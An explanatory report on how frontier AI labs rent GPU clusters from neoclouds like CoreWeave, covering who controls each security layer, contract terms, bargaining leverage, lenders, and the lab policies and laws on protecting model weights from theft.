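# Frontier AI labs, rented neocloud capacity and who sets the security terms

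## What does a frontier lab hand over when it rents a neocloud's machines?

A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out clusters of GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run AI models. Well-known neoclouds include CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. Their customers include frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A lab that rents from a neocloud puts some of its most valuable files on another company's servers, often in a building owned by a third company, and relies on both companies for part of its security. The lab's contracts determine how much say it has over that security. Most of these contracts are secret, but a few are partly public because CoreWeave is listed on Nasdaq and must file its important agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

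Hyperscalers are large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, that sell computing power alongside databases, storage and business software to all kinds of customers. Neoclouds sell mainly GPU capacity. According to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), neoclouds took in more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the last quarter, over three times the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) credit a colleague at the research firm SemiAnalysis with coining the term "neocloud" around October 2024. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists hyperscalers as the company's main competitors and says several of them are also customers.

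Labs rent from neoclouds mainly because they need more GPUs than they can get elsewhere. Demand keeps exceeding what the hyperscalers can supply, according to Synergy Research Group. A lab that builds its own data centers must first find land, a power connection and a construction crew. CoreWeave advertises early access to each new generation of Nvidia chips. It grew from 10 data centers and about 70 megawatts of active power at the end of 2023 to 43 data centers and more than 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, but in August 2026 its chief executive told analysts that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

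### What a lab stands to lose

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They sit in ordinary files, and whoever copies the files can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering. A thief gets the result of all that for the price of a copy. A competitor could then adapt the model or sell access to it at "negligible marginal cost", in the words of *CloakLM* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of hiding weights in GPU memory. (The competitor would still need GPUs to run it on, so the saving is on the model and not on the service.)

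Theft also does harm beyond the lab's business. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the results of that training are stored partly in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage by stealing the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to disclose a theft. The report also cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and it describes security across developers as uneven.

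Renting matters more for inference, the everyday running of a finished model for its users, than for training. Training tends to run on purpose-built clusters with tight control over how each machine is set up. Inference has to spread over many sites and rented machines, where the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. *CloakLM* draws this contrast to explain why its defence covers only inference. The difference is one of degree, because labs also train on rented clusters.

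Besides the weights, the machines hold training data, which may include licensed or private material. They also hold the lab's code, which contains the algorithms that make training work. A competitor who learned those algorithms could build a similar model without stealing anything further. Users' conversations pass through the servers during inference. The lab also depends on the cluster to keep running, because a failure stops a training run or takes a product offline. CoreWeave warns investors of outages, physical and electronic break-ins, and malfeasance by employees, former employees and contractors.

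### Who controls each layer

A rented cluster is a stack of layers, and an attacker who controls a lower one can often get at the ones above it.

The land and the power supply are the bottom layer. CoreWeave has mostly leased space in other companies' data centers and has only recently begun to develop its own, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. In some leased buildings, the landlord controls the generators and fuel tanks.

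A lab also hands over control of the building and its guards. CoreWeave describes fenced sites without signs, round-the-clock guards, biometric checks for its employees and cameras at every access point on its security page. It also requires its data center landlords to follow two common frameworks: SOC 2, under which an outside auditor reports on a company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. But in its annual report, CoreWeave tells investors, "We do not control the operation of these third-party facilities," and says that although it reviews the landlords' security, it cannot promise that their measures will suffice. A lab has to care about both the requirements and the risk that landlords fall short, because its own contract is with CoreWeave and not with the landlord. Any duty it wants the guards to observe therefore has to pass from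 one contract to the next, which lawyers call flow-down.

The building houses the servers, the network that joins them, and their firmware, the low-level software stored on the components. Parts fail constantly in a large cluster, and someone has to replace them at the rack, work the industry calls "smart hands". OpenAI's rental agreement with CoreWeave assigns this work to CoreWeave, so CoreWeave's technicians handle the hardware even where they have no password to the software.

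The management plane is the set of systems a provider uses to start, update, monitor and repair servers. It usually has its own network and a small separate processor on each server, which works even when the server is off. Whoever controls it can restart a machine or load different software onto it, underneath anything the customer has installed. Providers have good reasons not to share it. Nanos and colleagues, who tested the clusters of 25 neoclouds over four months, advise them never to let a customer reach the management network or the management ports of the newer network cards. These cards run their own operating systems and are not wiped when the server is, so one customer's tampering could remain when the next customer uses the machine.

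The operating system and the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, come above that. The lab's own code and weights are at the top.

Three arrangements divide these layers differently. In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and rents only space, power and cooling. In a bare metal rental, the provider owns the servers and hands over whole physical machines without virtualisation software, which splits one server into several virtual ones, and the customer installs its own software. In a managed cloud, the provider also runs the operating system and the scheduler, and the customer submits jobs.

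| Layer | Colocation | Bare metal | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Landlord and utility | Neocloud or its landlord, and utility | Neocloud or its landlord, and utility |
| Building and guards | Landlord | Neocloud or its landlord | Neocloud or its landlord |
| Servers, network and firmware | Lab | Neocloud | Neocloud |
| Management plane | Lab | Usually the neocloud, sometimes with limits that the lab sets | Neocloud |
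| Operating system and scheduler | Lab | Lab | Neocloud; the lab has some choice of versions and timing |
| Lab's code and weights | Lab | Lab | Lab |

The evidence is strongest for the managed column, because CoreWeave publishes a layer-by-layer list for its managed service. The service runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for scheduling software across many machines. CoreWeave is responsible for everything up to a healthy server with working drivers. Customers can choose when to take a new operating system image, but CoreWeave moves them off versions that have reached end of life. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model*, its formal statement of the split, makes the client responsible for whatever is within the client's absolute control.

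The bare metal column is based on the OpenAI agreement and on Nanos and colleagues, who report that frontier labs take bare metal clusters and generally give the operator only read-only access. Read-only access cannot fully describe the management plane, since somebody still has to restart and repair the machines, and the split of control between lab and operator probably varies from deal to deal. The colocation column is inferred from CoreWeave's position as a tenant in other companies' buildings.

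Companies use "bare metal" for both a technical design and a type of rental. CoreWeave's managed service is bare metal too in the technical sense, because it has no virtualisation layer and the network cards keep customers apart, but CoreWeave supplies the operating system. Nebius and Crusoe do put a virtual machine layer on their servers, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, even though they rent each GPU server whole to one customer. These are standard products, and a frontier lab may negotiate something else. From here on, "bare metal" means the rental in which the customer installs its own software.

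Renting bare-metal machines gives a lab more control than a managed cloud does, but not control of the whole security stack (the firmware, operating system, identity, key, network and monitoring controls that protect a cluster). The lab can choose its operating system, decide who may log in and hold its own encryption keys, but it normally has to ask the neocloud for any control over the firmware and the management plane.

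### How the contract papers fit together

The table describes defaults. The parties can move any of the lines in writing, and they do so in several documents at once.

A master services agreement sets the general terms, such as confidentiality, liability and termination, for everything one company buys from another. On its own, it might not commit the customer to buy anything. An order form under the agreement sets the amount and type of capacity, the start date and the price for a particular purchase. Exhibits contain the detailed rules. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed on 7 and 8 May 2025, has exhibits on service levels, acceptable use, data processing, health data, maintenance and security. The security exhibit, Exhibit E, contains CoreWeave's minimum security standards for the deal. CoreWeave filed the main text with some passages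 redacted, but the public has only the title of Exhibit E.

If the documents in the OpenAI agreement conflict, the order form prevails over the exhibits, the exhibits over the main text, and the main text over CoreWeave's technical documentation. Suppose the security exhibit required one guard at each entrance and the order form for a particular site required two. The site would need two. An order form could also lower a standard set in the exhibit. The public can read little beyond the main text, which shows how the deal works but not how strict the security is.

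Neocloud contracts usually contain a take-or-pay commitment, under which the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity this way, under contracts that average about five years, and it borrows against them to buy the hardware. Customers do not normally have to pay for machines that the provider fails to supply, and under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, fees generally stop while CoreWeave suspends the service. But a lab that moves its work elsewhere because it no longer trusts a site's security has to keep paying for the reserved capacity unless a clause in the contract lets it out.

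### What leverage means

A lab's leverage over security terms consists of three abilities: getting the provider to put a promise in writing, getting the provider to keep it, and getting a remedy if the provider breaks it. A lab can have one of these without the others.

A lab has to bargain for written security commitments, and often pay for them. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave lets it request stricter security than the standard. CoreWeave must provide it unless the request is impracticable, but only after the two agree on an order form that adds the cost and a margin to the fees. A smaller customer might get only the provider's usual terms.

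The lab relies on people and systems it may never see to carry out the security terms in its contract. If the contract allows only vetted technicians into the hall that holds the lab's servers, the landlord's guards have to know the rule, the neocloud has to keep the list of names current, and somebody has to notice when an unlisted visitor gets in. To have much more than a written promise, the lab needs some way to check, such as an audit, a test of its own or an employee on site.

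A remedy can be money, a right to have the fault fixed, or a right to leave the contract. None of these can retrieve a copy of the weights once someone has made it. A remedy can still discourage carelessness by making it expensive for the provider, and how well it does so depends on the size of the penalty. The OpenAI agreement sets a separate ceiling on liability for breaches of the security standards, but CoreWeave redacted the figure.

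## How dependent are labs and neoclouds on each other, and who has the stronger hand?

A lab can insist on strict security only if the neocloud would rather accept the terms than lose the order. Labs need GPUs sooner than they can build their own sites, and neoclouds need large customers whose contracts they can borrow against, so both have something to lose if talks fail. On the public evidence, a big lab has the most leverage just before it signs an order and much less afterwards. The lab's leverage also depends on when it signs. When OpenAI signed with CoreWeave in March 2025, CoreWeave was about to go public and had been getting most of its revenue from one customer. By August 2026, CoreWeave had almost no near-term capacity left to sell.

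### What the labs depend on

OpenAI placed three orders with CoreWeave in 2025, worth up to about $22.4 billion in total. In March it committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, and CoreWeave announced expansions of up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an unsigned online guide that reproduces passages from the company's filings, lists two master services agreements between the companies, dated 7 March and 8 May 2025. It links the September order to the May agreement. The $11.9 billion order came with the March agreement, so OpenAI's largest purchase may not carry the security terms in the May agreement.

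CoreWeave in effect paid OpenAI to sign. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the SEC, records 9 million shares that the company issued in March 2025 as a "contract incentive". They were worth $350 million, almost 3% of the value of the order. CoreWeave disclosed the contract on 10 March and priced its share sale on 27 March. Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue, and a second very large customer gave investors less reason to worry about that dependence. The filings do not describe the negotiation, so the link between the timing and the payment is an inference. But CoreWeave would have had little reason to pay a customer to sign if it had more buyers than machines. The shares gave OpenAI about 2% of CoreWeave, too small a stake to control how the company runs its sites.

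OpenAI has other sources of computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) mentions Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The CoreWeave orders are worth less than a twentieth of that. The comparison is rough because Stargate is a plan while the CoreWeave orders are signed contracts, but it suggests that OpenAI could withstand a dispute with CoreWeave.

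Anthropic signed a multi-year contract with CoreWeave in April 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the reported size as $6.8 billion and notes that the deal appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. Outsiders therefore can't read the contract, but they can read Anthropic's IPO prospectus. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion by 30 September 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. At its reported size, the CoreWeave deal is less than 1% of that total.

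*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) collects the terms of the larger deals from the prospectus. The table below lists the cloud contracts but not the equipment that Anthropic leases or buys directly.

| Supplier | Stated amount and term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
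| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | After an unfixed material breach, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or an unfixed material breach |
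| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | After missed delivery milestones or an unfixed material breach; either side can end most of the deal if Lambda does not secure its building in time |

Contracts with two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, make up about a tenth of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic could leave them somewhat more easily than it could leave Google or Amazon, mostly because it can end the contracts if the machines arrive late. None of the termination rights in this summary is specifically for poor security. To leave over a security failure, Anthropic would have to show that the failure was a material breach and then give the supplier a chance to fix it.

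The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus describe a buyer that is short of computing power. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic warned that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to computing power. In the amended version, Anthropic says it competes for capacity with much richer companies, many of which have their own data centers and chip designs, according to Financial Express. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power.

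Money is less of a constraint than capacity. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It can pay for stricter security, but if a supplier refuses to provide it, Anthropic may not be able to find another with machines available.

Hyperscalers are an awkward alternative to neoclouds for Anthropic because they both sell its models and compete with them. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Amazon also holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. A security dispute with one of these companies could therefore affect Anthropic's sales and financing. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity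 Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from all three because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. Most neoclouds are simpler to deal with because they do not sell frontier models of their own.

Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI develops Grok, a direct competitor to Anthropic's Claude. This is the clearest sign of how far scarcity can push a lab. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes renting capacity to Anthropic at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, while training Grok 5 at Colossus II. The original price was $1.25 billion a month, and the enlarged deal would reach about $3.1 billion a month. After the initial periods, either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice. A lab with plenty of alternatives would probably not run its models in a competitor's data center,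 especially if the competitor could cancel at such short notice.

Anthropic is also moving towards dedicated data centers and chips that it leases directly, according to Reuters. That improves its position in future negotiations but does little to meet its capacity needs this quarter. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a new site can take longer.

### What CoreWeave depends on

CoreWeave depends so heavily on Microsoft that it has to listen to it. Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, up from 62% in 2024 and 35% in 2023, according to the annual report passages in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. No other customer provided as much as 10% in 2025. Microsoft also accounted for 68% of what customers owed CoreWeave at the end of that year.

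CoreWeave's future revenue looks less dependent on a single customer. Its backlog is the revenue it expects from signed contracts it has yet to fulfil. According to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an automated summary of a call with analysts, the backlog was $55.6 billion at the end of September 2025, and no customer accounted for more than 35% of it, down from 85% at the start of the year. The backlog had reached $132.5 billion by 30 September 2026, according to CoreWeave's quarterly results release, *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026). The 35% figure predates most of that growth, so the largest customer's share may have risen or fallen since.

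OpenAI's 2025 orders would make up at most 17% of CoreWeave's latest backlog, even if OpenAI had not yet used any of the capacity. CoreWeave lists OpenAI among the customers that expanded their business in the third quarter of 2026, but gives no amount. Meta's September 2025 order was worth up to $14.2 billion. CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading model developers use its services. CoreWeave would not collapse if one of them left, but replacing an order of $10 billion or more would take time because few companies can sign one.

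CoreWeave's finances leave little room for such a loss. CNA (2026) put its total debt at about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, against a market value of $27 billion on 10 November. Its shares had fallen by more than 40% in a month as investors worried about heavy borrowing and rising interest rates. Debt had been $21.6 billion at the end of 2025, though that figure comes from a different source and may not treat leases the same way. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's net interest costs were $846 million, about four times the $207 million it earned from operations.

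CoreWeave also has to keep raising money. It expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and sites in 2026, against revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion. Lenders supply much of the difference, and customers supply some of it by paying early. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November results, well over twice its third-quarter revenue. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNA's readers that "customer contracts come first, and investment follows."

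Paying early weakens a lab's bargaining position with CoreWeave. The lab can make payment conditional on a security requirement, but once it has paid, it has to rely on CoreWeave to deliver, and lenders already have first claim on many of the machines.

Some evidence suggests that customers use this position to dictate technical details. CoreWeave told investors that all its GPUs came from Nvidia because of obligations in its customer contracts. In its annual report, it says that customers may influence its plans by requiring particular features, and that those who cannot get them may go to a competitor or build their own. It adds that such features can take a lot of engineering time and may not suit other customers. A separate repair procedure for one lab's servers would raise the same difficulty. This evidence shows that CoreWeave builds to customers' specifications when enough money depends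 on it, but it doesn't prove that labs get the security they want.

### From outside options to lock-in

A party to a negotiation can demand more when it has a better outside option, which is what it can do if the talks fail. If a lab and CoreWeave can't agree, the lab can wait, rent from someone else or build its own site, and CoreWeave can offer the same machines to another customer.

A lab's bargaining power depends heavily on which chips it can use. Anthropic runs its models on Google and Amazon chips as well as on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so it can turn to suppliers that do not depend on Nvidia. A lab whose software works well only on Nvidia GPUs has fewer options, and switching neoclouds may not help it much because the new one is waiting for the same chips.

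In August 2026, scarcity favoured CoreWeave. Besides the "sold out" remark, Gerut reports Intrator saying that prices for Nvidia's newest GPUs, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. Customers had added about $25 billion of net new commitments early in the third quarter. A lab that held up an order to argue about guards or firmware risked losing the capacity to another customer.

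"Near-term" is an important qualification, though, because the largest orders are often for sites that are not yet running. At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power and was using just over 1.7 gigawatts. It had presumably already promised much of the rest to customers. Where it had not, a lab could still ask for changes to the building, the network or the access rules before construction finished, and CoreWeave needed a signed contract to help finance the site. A lab that wants a separate hall has a better chance of getting one at these sites than in a building full of running servers.

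Evidence about the market was mixed by November. CNA reported that hyperscalers' recent results suggested construction delays and slower growth in spending, but CoreWeave's backlog grew by $28 billion in the third quarter, so there was still demand for its machines. Investors, however, had become less confident in its debt. That could strengthen a lab with cash, because an early payment is worth more to a company that finds it expensive to borrow. A lab might offer to pay early in return for tighter security, though no published contract shows such a trade.

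Large customers are also worth more to CoreWeave than the fees they pay, because a contract with a reliable payer makes borrowing cheaper. CoreWeave's first big GPU loan, in 2023, had an effective interest rate of 15%. A 2024 loan cost 10%, and an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, rated investment grade, had a fixed rate of about 5.9%. The ordinary notes CoreWeave sold in 2025 carried a rate of 9.25%, at which the $8.5 billion would cost about $285 million more a year. Customer quality explains only part of that saving, because the loan also has collateral and market conditions had changed. CoreWeave still has a reason to make concessions to a customer that lenders trust, and much less reason to make them to a small AI company with a short record.

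Once a lab has signed a take-or-pay contract, leaving is expensive. The lab has also planned its training runs around the cluster, moved its data there and perhaps turned down other capacity. If it later wants better cameras or fewer technicians in the hall, it has to rely on the existing contract terms.

CoreWeave has also made commitments that are hard to reverse. It has bought machines to suit the customer and borrowed to pay for them, and it must repay the loans on schedule whether or not the site is ready. In 2025 it paid $4.4 billion in interest and principal, more than the $3.1 billion its operations brought in. It can hardly afford a long interruption in a big customer's payments. But take-or-pay terms oblige the lab to keep paying, which limits how far it can exploit CoreWeave's weakness during the contract.

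A lab regains leverage when it wants to buy more. OpenAI came back to CoreWeave twice in 2025 and again in 2026. According to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, existing customers accounted for about 85% of CoreWeave's revenue growth in 2025. With each new order, the lab can ask for terms it missed the first time. The order form is a good place for them because it prevails over the other contract documents. The lab can also ask CoreWeave to improve an older site as part of the new deal. A lab that has bought everything it needs may not get this chance until its contract runs out.

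### What the lenders want

Lenders have a strong interest in the contract between a lab and a neocloud, though they do not sign it. CoreWeave finances many of its machines through delayed draw term loans, which the borrower takes in instalments as it buys equipment. CoreWeave sets up a separate subsidiary for each loan and guarantees the debt. The lenders take first-priority security over the subsidiary's shares and nearly all its assets. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* describes the subsidiaries as a way for lenders to seize the GPUs and the payments from customer contracts without taking over the rest of the group.

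The loans also require customer deposits to cover operating expenses, administrative fees and scheduled loan payments before CoreWeave gets the remainder for general use. The safety of the loan therefore depends in large part on the customer's promise to pay.

It is unclear whether CoreWeave needs its lenders' consent to change a customer contract. The annual report's summary of the loan conditions covers new debt, dividends, other claims on the assets, asset sales and mergers, among other things, but not changes to customer contracts. However, the summary may leave out detailed conditions, and a lender whose repayment depends on one contract has reason to want a veto over amendments.

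Even without a veto, lenders' interests probably affect which security terms a lab can get. If OpenAI asks for extra guards and pays their cost plus a margin, as its agreement allows, the subsidiary's income rises and lenders have no reason to object. They would have good reason to object to large penalties, to security work that delays the start of payments, and to a right for OpenAI to leave after a serious security failure, which could stop the payments behind the loan. Neoclouds would therefore probably agree to paid upgrades more readily than to new ways out of the contract.

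Lenders can be flexible about this. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that it called its first designed for shorter customer contracts, which give lenders fewer years of guaranteed payments. Lenders might also accept a narrow security exit, perhaps at a higher interest rate.

### When a delay costs more than the upgrade

A lab may choose not to demand better security even when it can easily afford it, because the work could delay the cluster. The example below uses the size of OpenAI's March 2025 order, but the upgrade and the delay are invented.

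Spread evenly over five years, $11.9 billion comes to about $200 million a month, or $46 million a week. A security upgrade costing $100 million would add less than 1% to the price. If the work delays delivery and the lab loses a week's fee for each week of delay, the delay will cost the lab more than the upgrade after a little more than two weeks.

This calculation assumes that computing power is worth exactly what the lab pays for it. But a lab normally does not pay for machines until it gets them. If a week on the cluster is worth $46 million and the lab keeps its $46 million while it waits, it loses nothing. A delay costs the lab only the amount by which the machines' value to it exceeds the fee. If *F* is the weekly fee and *v* is the value to the lab of each dollar it spends on computing, the weekly loss is *F*(*v* − 1). An upgrade costing *U* is cheaper than the delay once the delay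 exceeds *U* / [*F*(*v* − 1)] weeks.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of what *v* might be. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That average includes research machines, which bring in no revenue directly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving cost.

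| Value of a dollar of computing to the lab | Net loss per week of delay | Delay that costs as much as the $100 million upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00: worth only its price | None | No delay is long enough |
| $1.25: the lab can rent a substitute for 25% more | About $11 million | Nearly nine weeks |
| $2.08: Anthropic's average revenue per compute dollar | About $50 million | About two weeks |
| $6.80: Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving cost | About $265 million | Less than three days |

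The two-week rule is about right for a company with Anthropic's average revenue, although the reasoning behind it is wrong. The bottom row is an extreme case because it assumes that paying customers are waiting for every machine and ignores the fees Anthropic pays to the companies that sell its models. The $1.25 row shows how much substitute capacity reduces the loss. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand outruns supply, usually at a higher unit price. If every provider is sold out, the lab bears the full loss.

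Revenue is an imperfect measure for research clusters, because a late training run may cost the lab nothing this month but a great deal next year if a competitor releases a better model first. If the five years start only on delivery, the lab gets the lost weeks back at the end, though on older chips. The example also leaves out the benefit of the upgrade, which depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft and how much a theft would cost.

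A delay also harms CoreWeave, which would go without $46 million of revenue each week while still owing interest on the hardware. A delay at one site can disrupt the whole company's plans. According to Alpha Spread, CoreWeave cut its forecast for 2025 capital spending by about 40% because one outside data center was late. The lab and CoreWeave therefore both have good reason to settle security requirements before construction starts, when builders can add a wall or a separate network without delaying the machines. If the lab raises them a month before handover, a $100 million request may become several times as expensive. Some work can wait until the cluster is running, but the lab then has to decide whether to put its model weights there before that work is finished.

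## What makes a lab ask for more than the industry's usual security?

A lab has reason to ask for stronger security when losing its models would do more harm, and when a public promise or a law makes it answerable for losing them. Both pressures grew between OpenAI's first CoreWeave order in March 2025 and the end of 2026. But the promises and laws mainly concern the lab's own conduct and barely mention the companies that own the machines, so they usually affect a neocloud only if the lab writes security requirements into the contract.

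### Which attackers to plan for

The industry's usual security is based on SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certificates. These show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but not which attackers it could stop. For example, an auditor can confirm that guards check every badge without assessing whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe a guard.

In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a scale that ranks security by the attackers a company can withstand. A company at security level 1 (SL1) can withstand amateurs, and one at SL2 can withstand professional hackers who spend little effort on any single target. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers routine operations by the states with the best hackers, and SL5 covers those states' top-priority operations. A state can attack whichever company in the supply chain has the weakest security, so a lab that wants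 SL4 for its weights also has to care about its neocloud's technicians and the guards employed by the data centre's landlord.

Anthropic cites this scale in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite lists SL4 among its recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic plans to do alone. He objects that Anthropic should at least try to meet a standard it wants everyone to meet. On his reading, Anthropic could rent a cluster below SL4 without violating the policy.

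### What the labs promise about other companies' buildings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one of two documents that contain its promises, ties safeguards to what a model can do. If a model reaches the High level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Critical-level rule matters more for rented machines because it applies to a training cluster long before the public can use the model.

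OpenAI (2026) published the other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It explains how the company meets its legal duties and covers severe risks from storing a model as well as from developing and using it, so weights on a rented server fall within its scope. OpenAI says it encrypts weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person's approval. Its only sentence on the building says that "access controls and inspections" protect the physical security of "hosting infrastructure". That wording fits a rented data center as well as one OpenAI owns, but OpenAI does not say who inspects or how often, and the framework never mentions compute suppliers.

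In a paper on its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI says more broadly that the security framework for every deployment of its models spans "information security, governance, and physical infrastructure". Taken literally, "every" includes rented sites, but the statement doesn't specify what a landlord must do.

Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. The page that logs its changes also lists security controls that Anthropic was planning in October 2024, and notes that the descriptions are non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). Some would help no matter who owned the machines, such as temporary access to weights that a second person must approve. Others don't clearly cover the supplier. Anthropic planned regular audits of its cloud environments to catch mistakes in how they were set up. It also planned to sweep physical premises for intruders and hidden listening devices,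 but didn't say whether that included other companies' data centers. The item on buying hardware securely covers employees' devices, not servers.

Despite these gaps, the labs may still set security requirements for their suppliers. Anthropic says it left out details that could help an attacker, and a lab would have the same reason to keep a supplier's duties in a confidential contract exhibit. But neither lab has published a standard for rented sites, so outsiders cannot hold either of them to one.

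### Whether a supplier's technician is an insider

A neocloud's technicians have authorized physical access to the servers a lab rents. The lab's definition of an insider can determine whether it has promised to protect its weights from them.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security had to stop. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. The policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month for the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

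The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* applies this policy to Anthropic's suppliers. It claims that model weights are at most as secure as the company hosting them. Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, which on the author's reading included teams at the hosting companies. Since Anthropic probably could not stop such a team, the author concludes that it was probably breaking its own policy.

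The first step of the argument is sound for most rented clusters, where the host controls the firmware and the management plane. Encryption that keeps weights hidden while the GPUs use them would weaken the claim. The last step is a judgment about what Anthropic could withstand, and the post cites no known theft to support it.

The dispute is mostly about the middle step. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern. The post's author took this to mean that Anthropic regards its compute providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes. The author inferred this definition from Clinton's reply, and Anthropic did not write it. It also stretches the word "insiders", which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's own employees and contractors.

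If this reading of Anthropic's 2025 policy is correct, the policy gave Anthropic no reason to ask a host for protection against the host's own executives. Anthropic would still have had a reason to ask for background checks and escorts for ordinary technicians, because the policy excluded only insiders who were sophisticated or working for a state. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, because OpenAI says it screens "employees and contractors", which may or may not include people who work for a company it rents from.

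Anthropic seems to have moved back towards a stricter position. Zvi reads the 2026 rewrite as requiring protection against insiders and recommending that the industry extend this to a company's own chief executive. The second part is also only a recommendation, but a lab that denies its own chief executive unsupervised access to the weights can hardly allow it to a supplier's.

### What the law requires

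Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and place them on the market to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A lab cannot meet that duty by securing its software alone. But the article does not mention the building's owner or require particular terms in the lab's hosting contract.

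The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security chapter turns the Act's general duty into a list of measures. OpenAI's sentence about hosting infrastructure appears in the part of its framework that addresses that chapter. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for following the code.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also puts the duty on the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework, which must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has not published the weights themselves, so the duty would cover a finished model that serves customers from rented machines as well as one still in training. The law does not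 require the developer to pass the duty on to its suppliers.

Under California law, a developer writes the framework it must follow, so it largely decides how strict its duty is. If OpenAI had promised that its own staff would inspect every rented site each year, it would need CoreWeave's agreement to let them in. Its promise of "access controls and inspections" is much easier to keep, and an ordinary data center with guards and an outside auditor could probably satisfy it.

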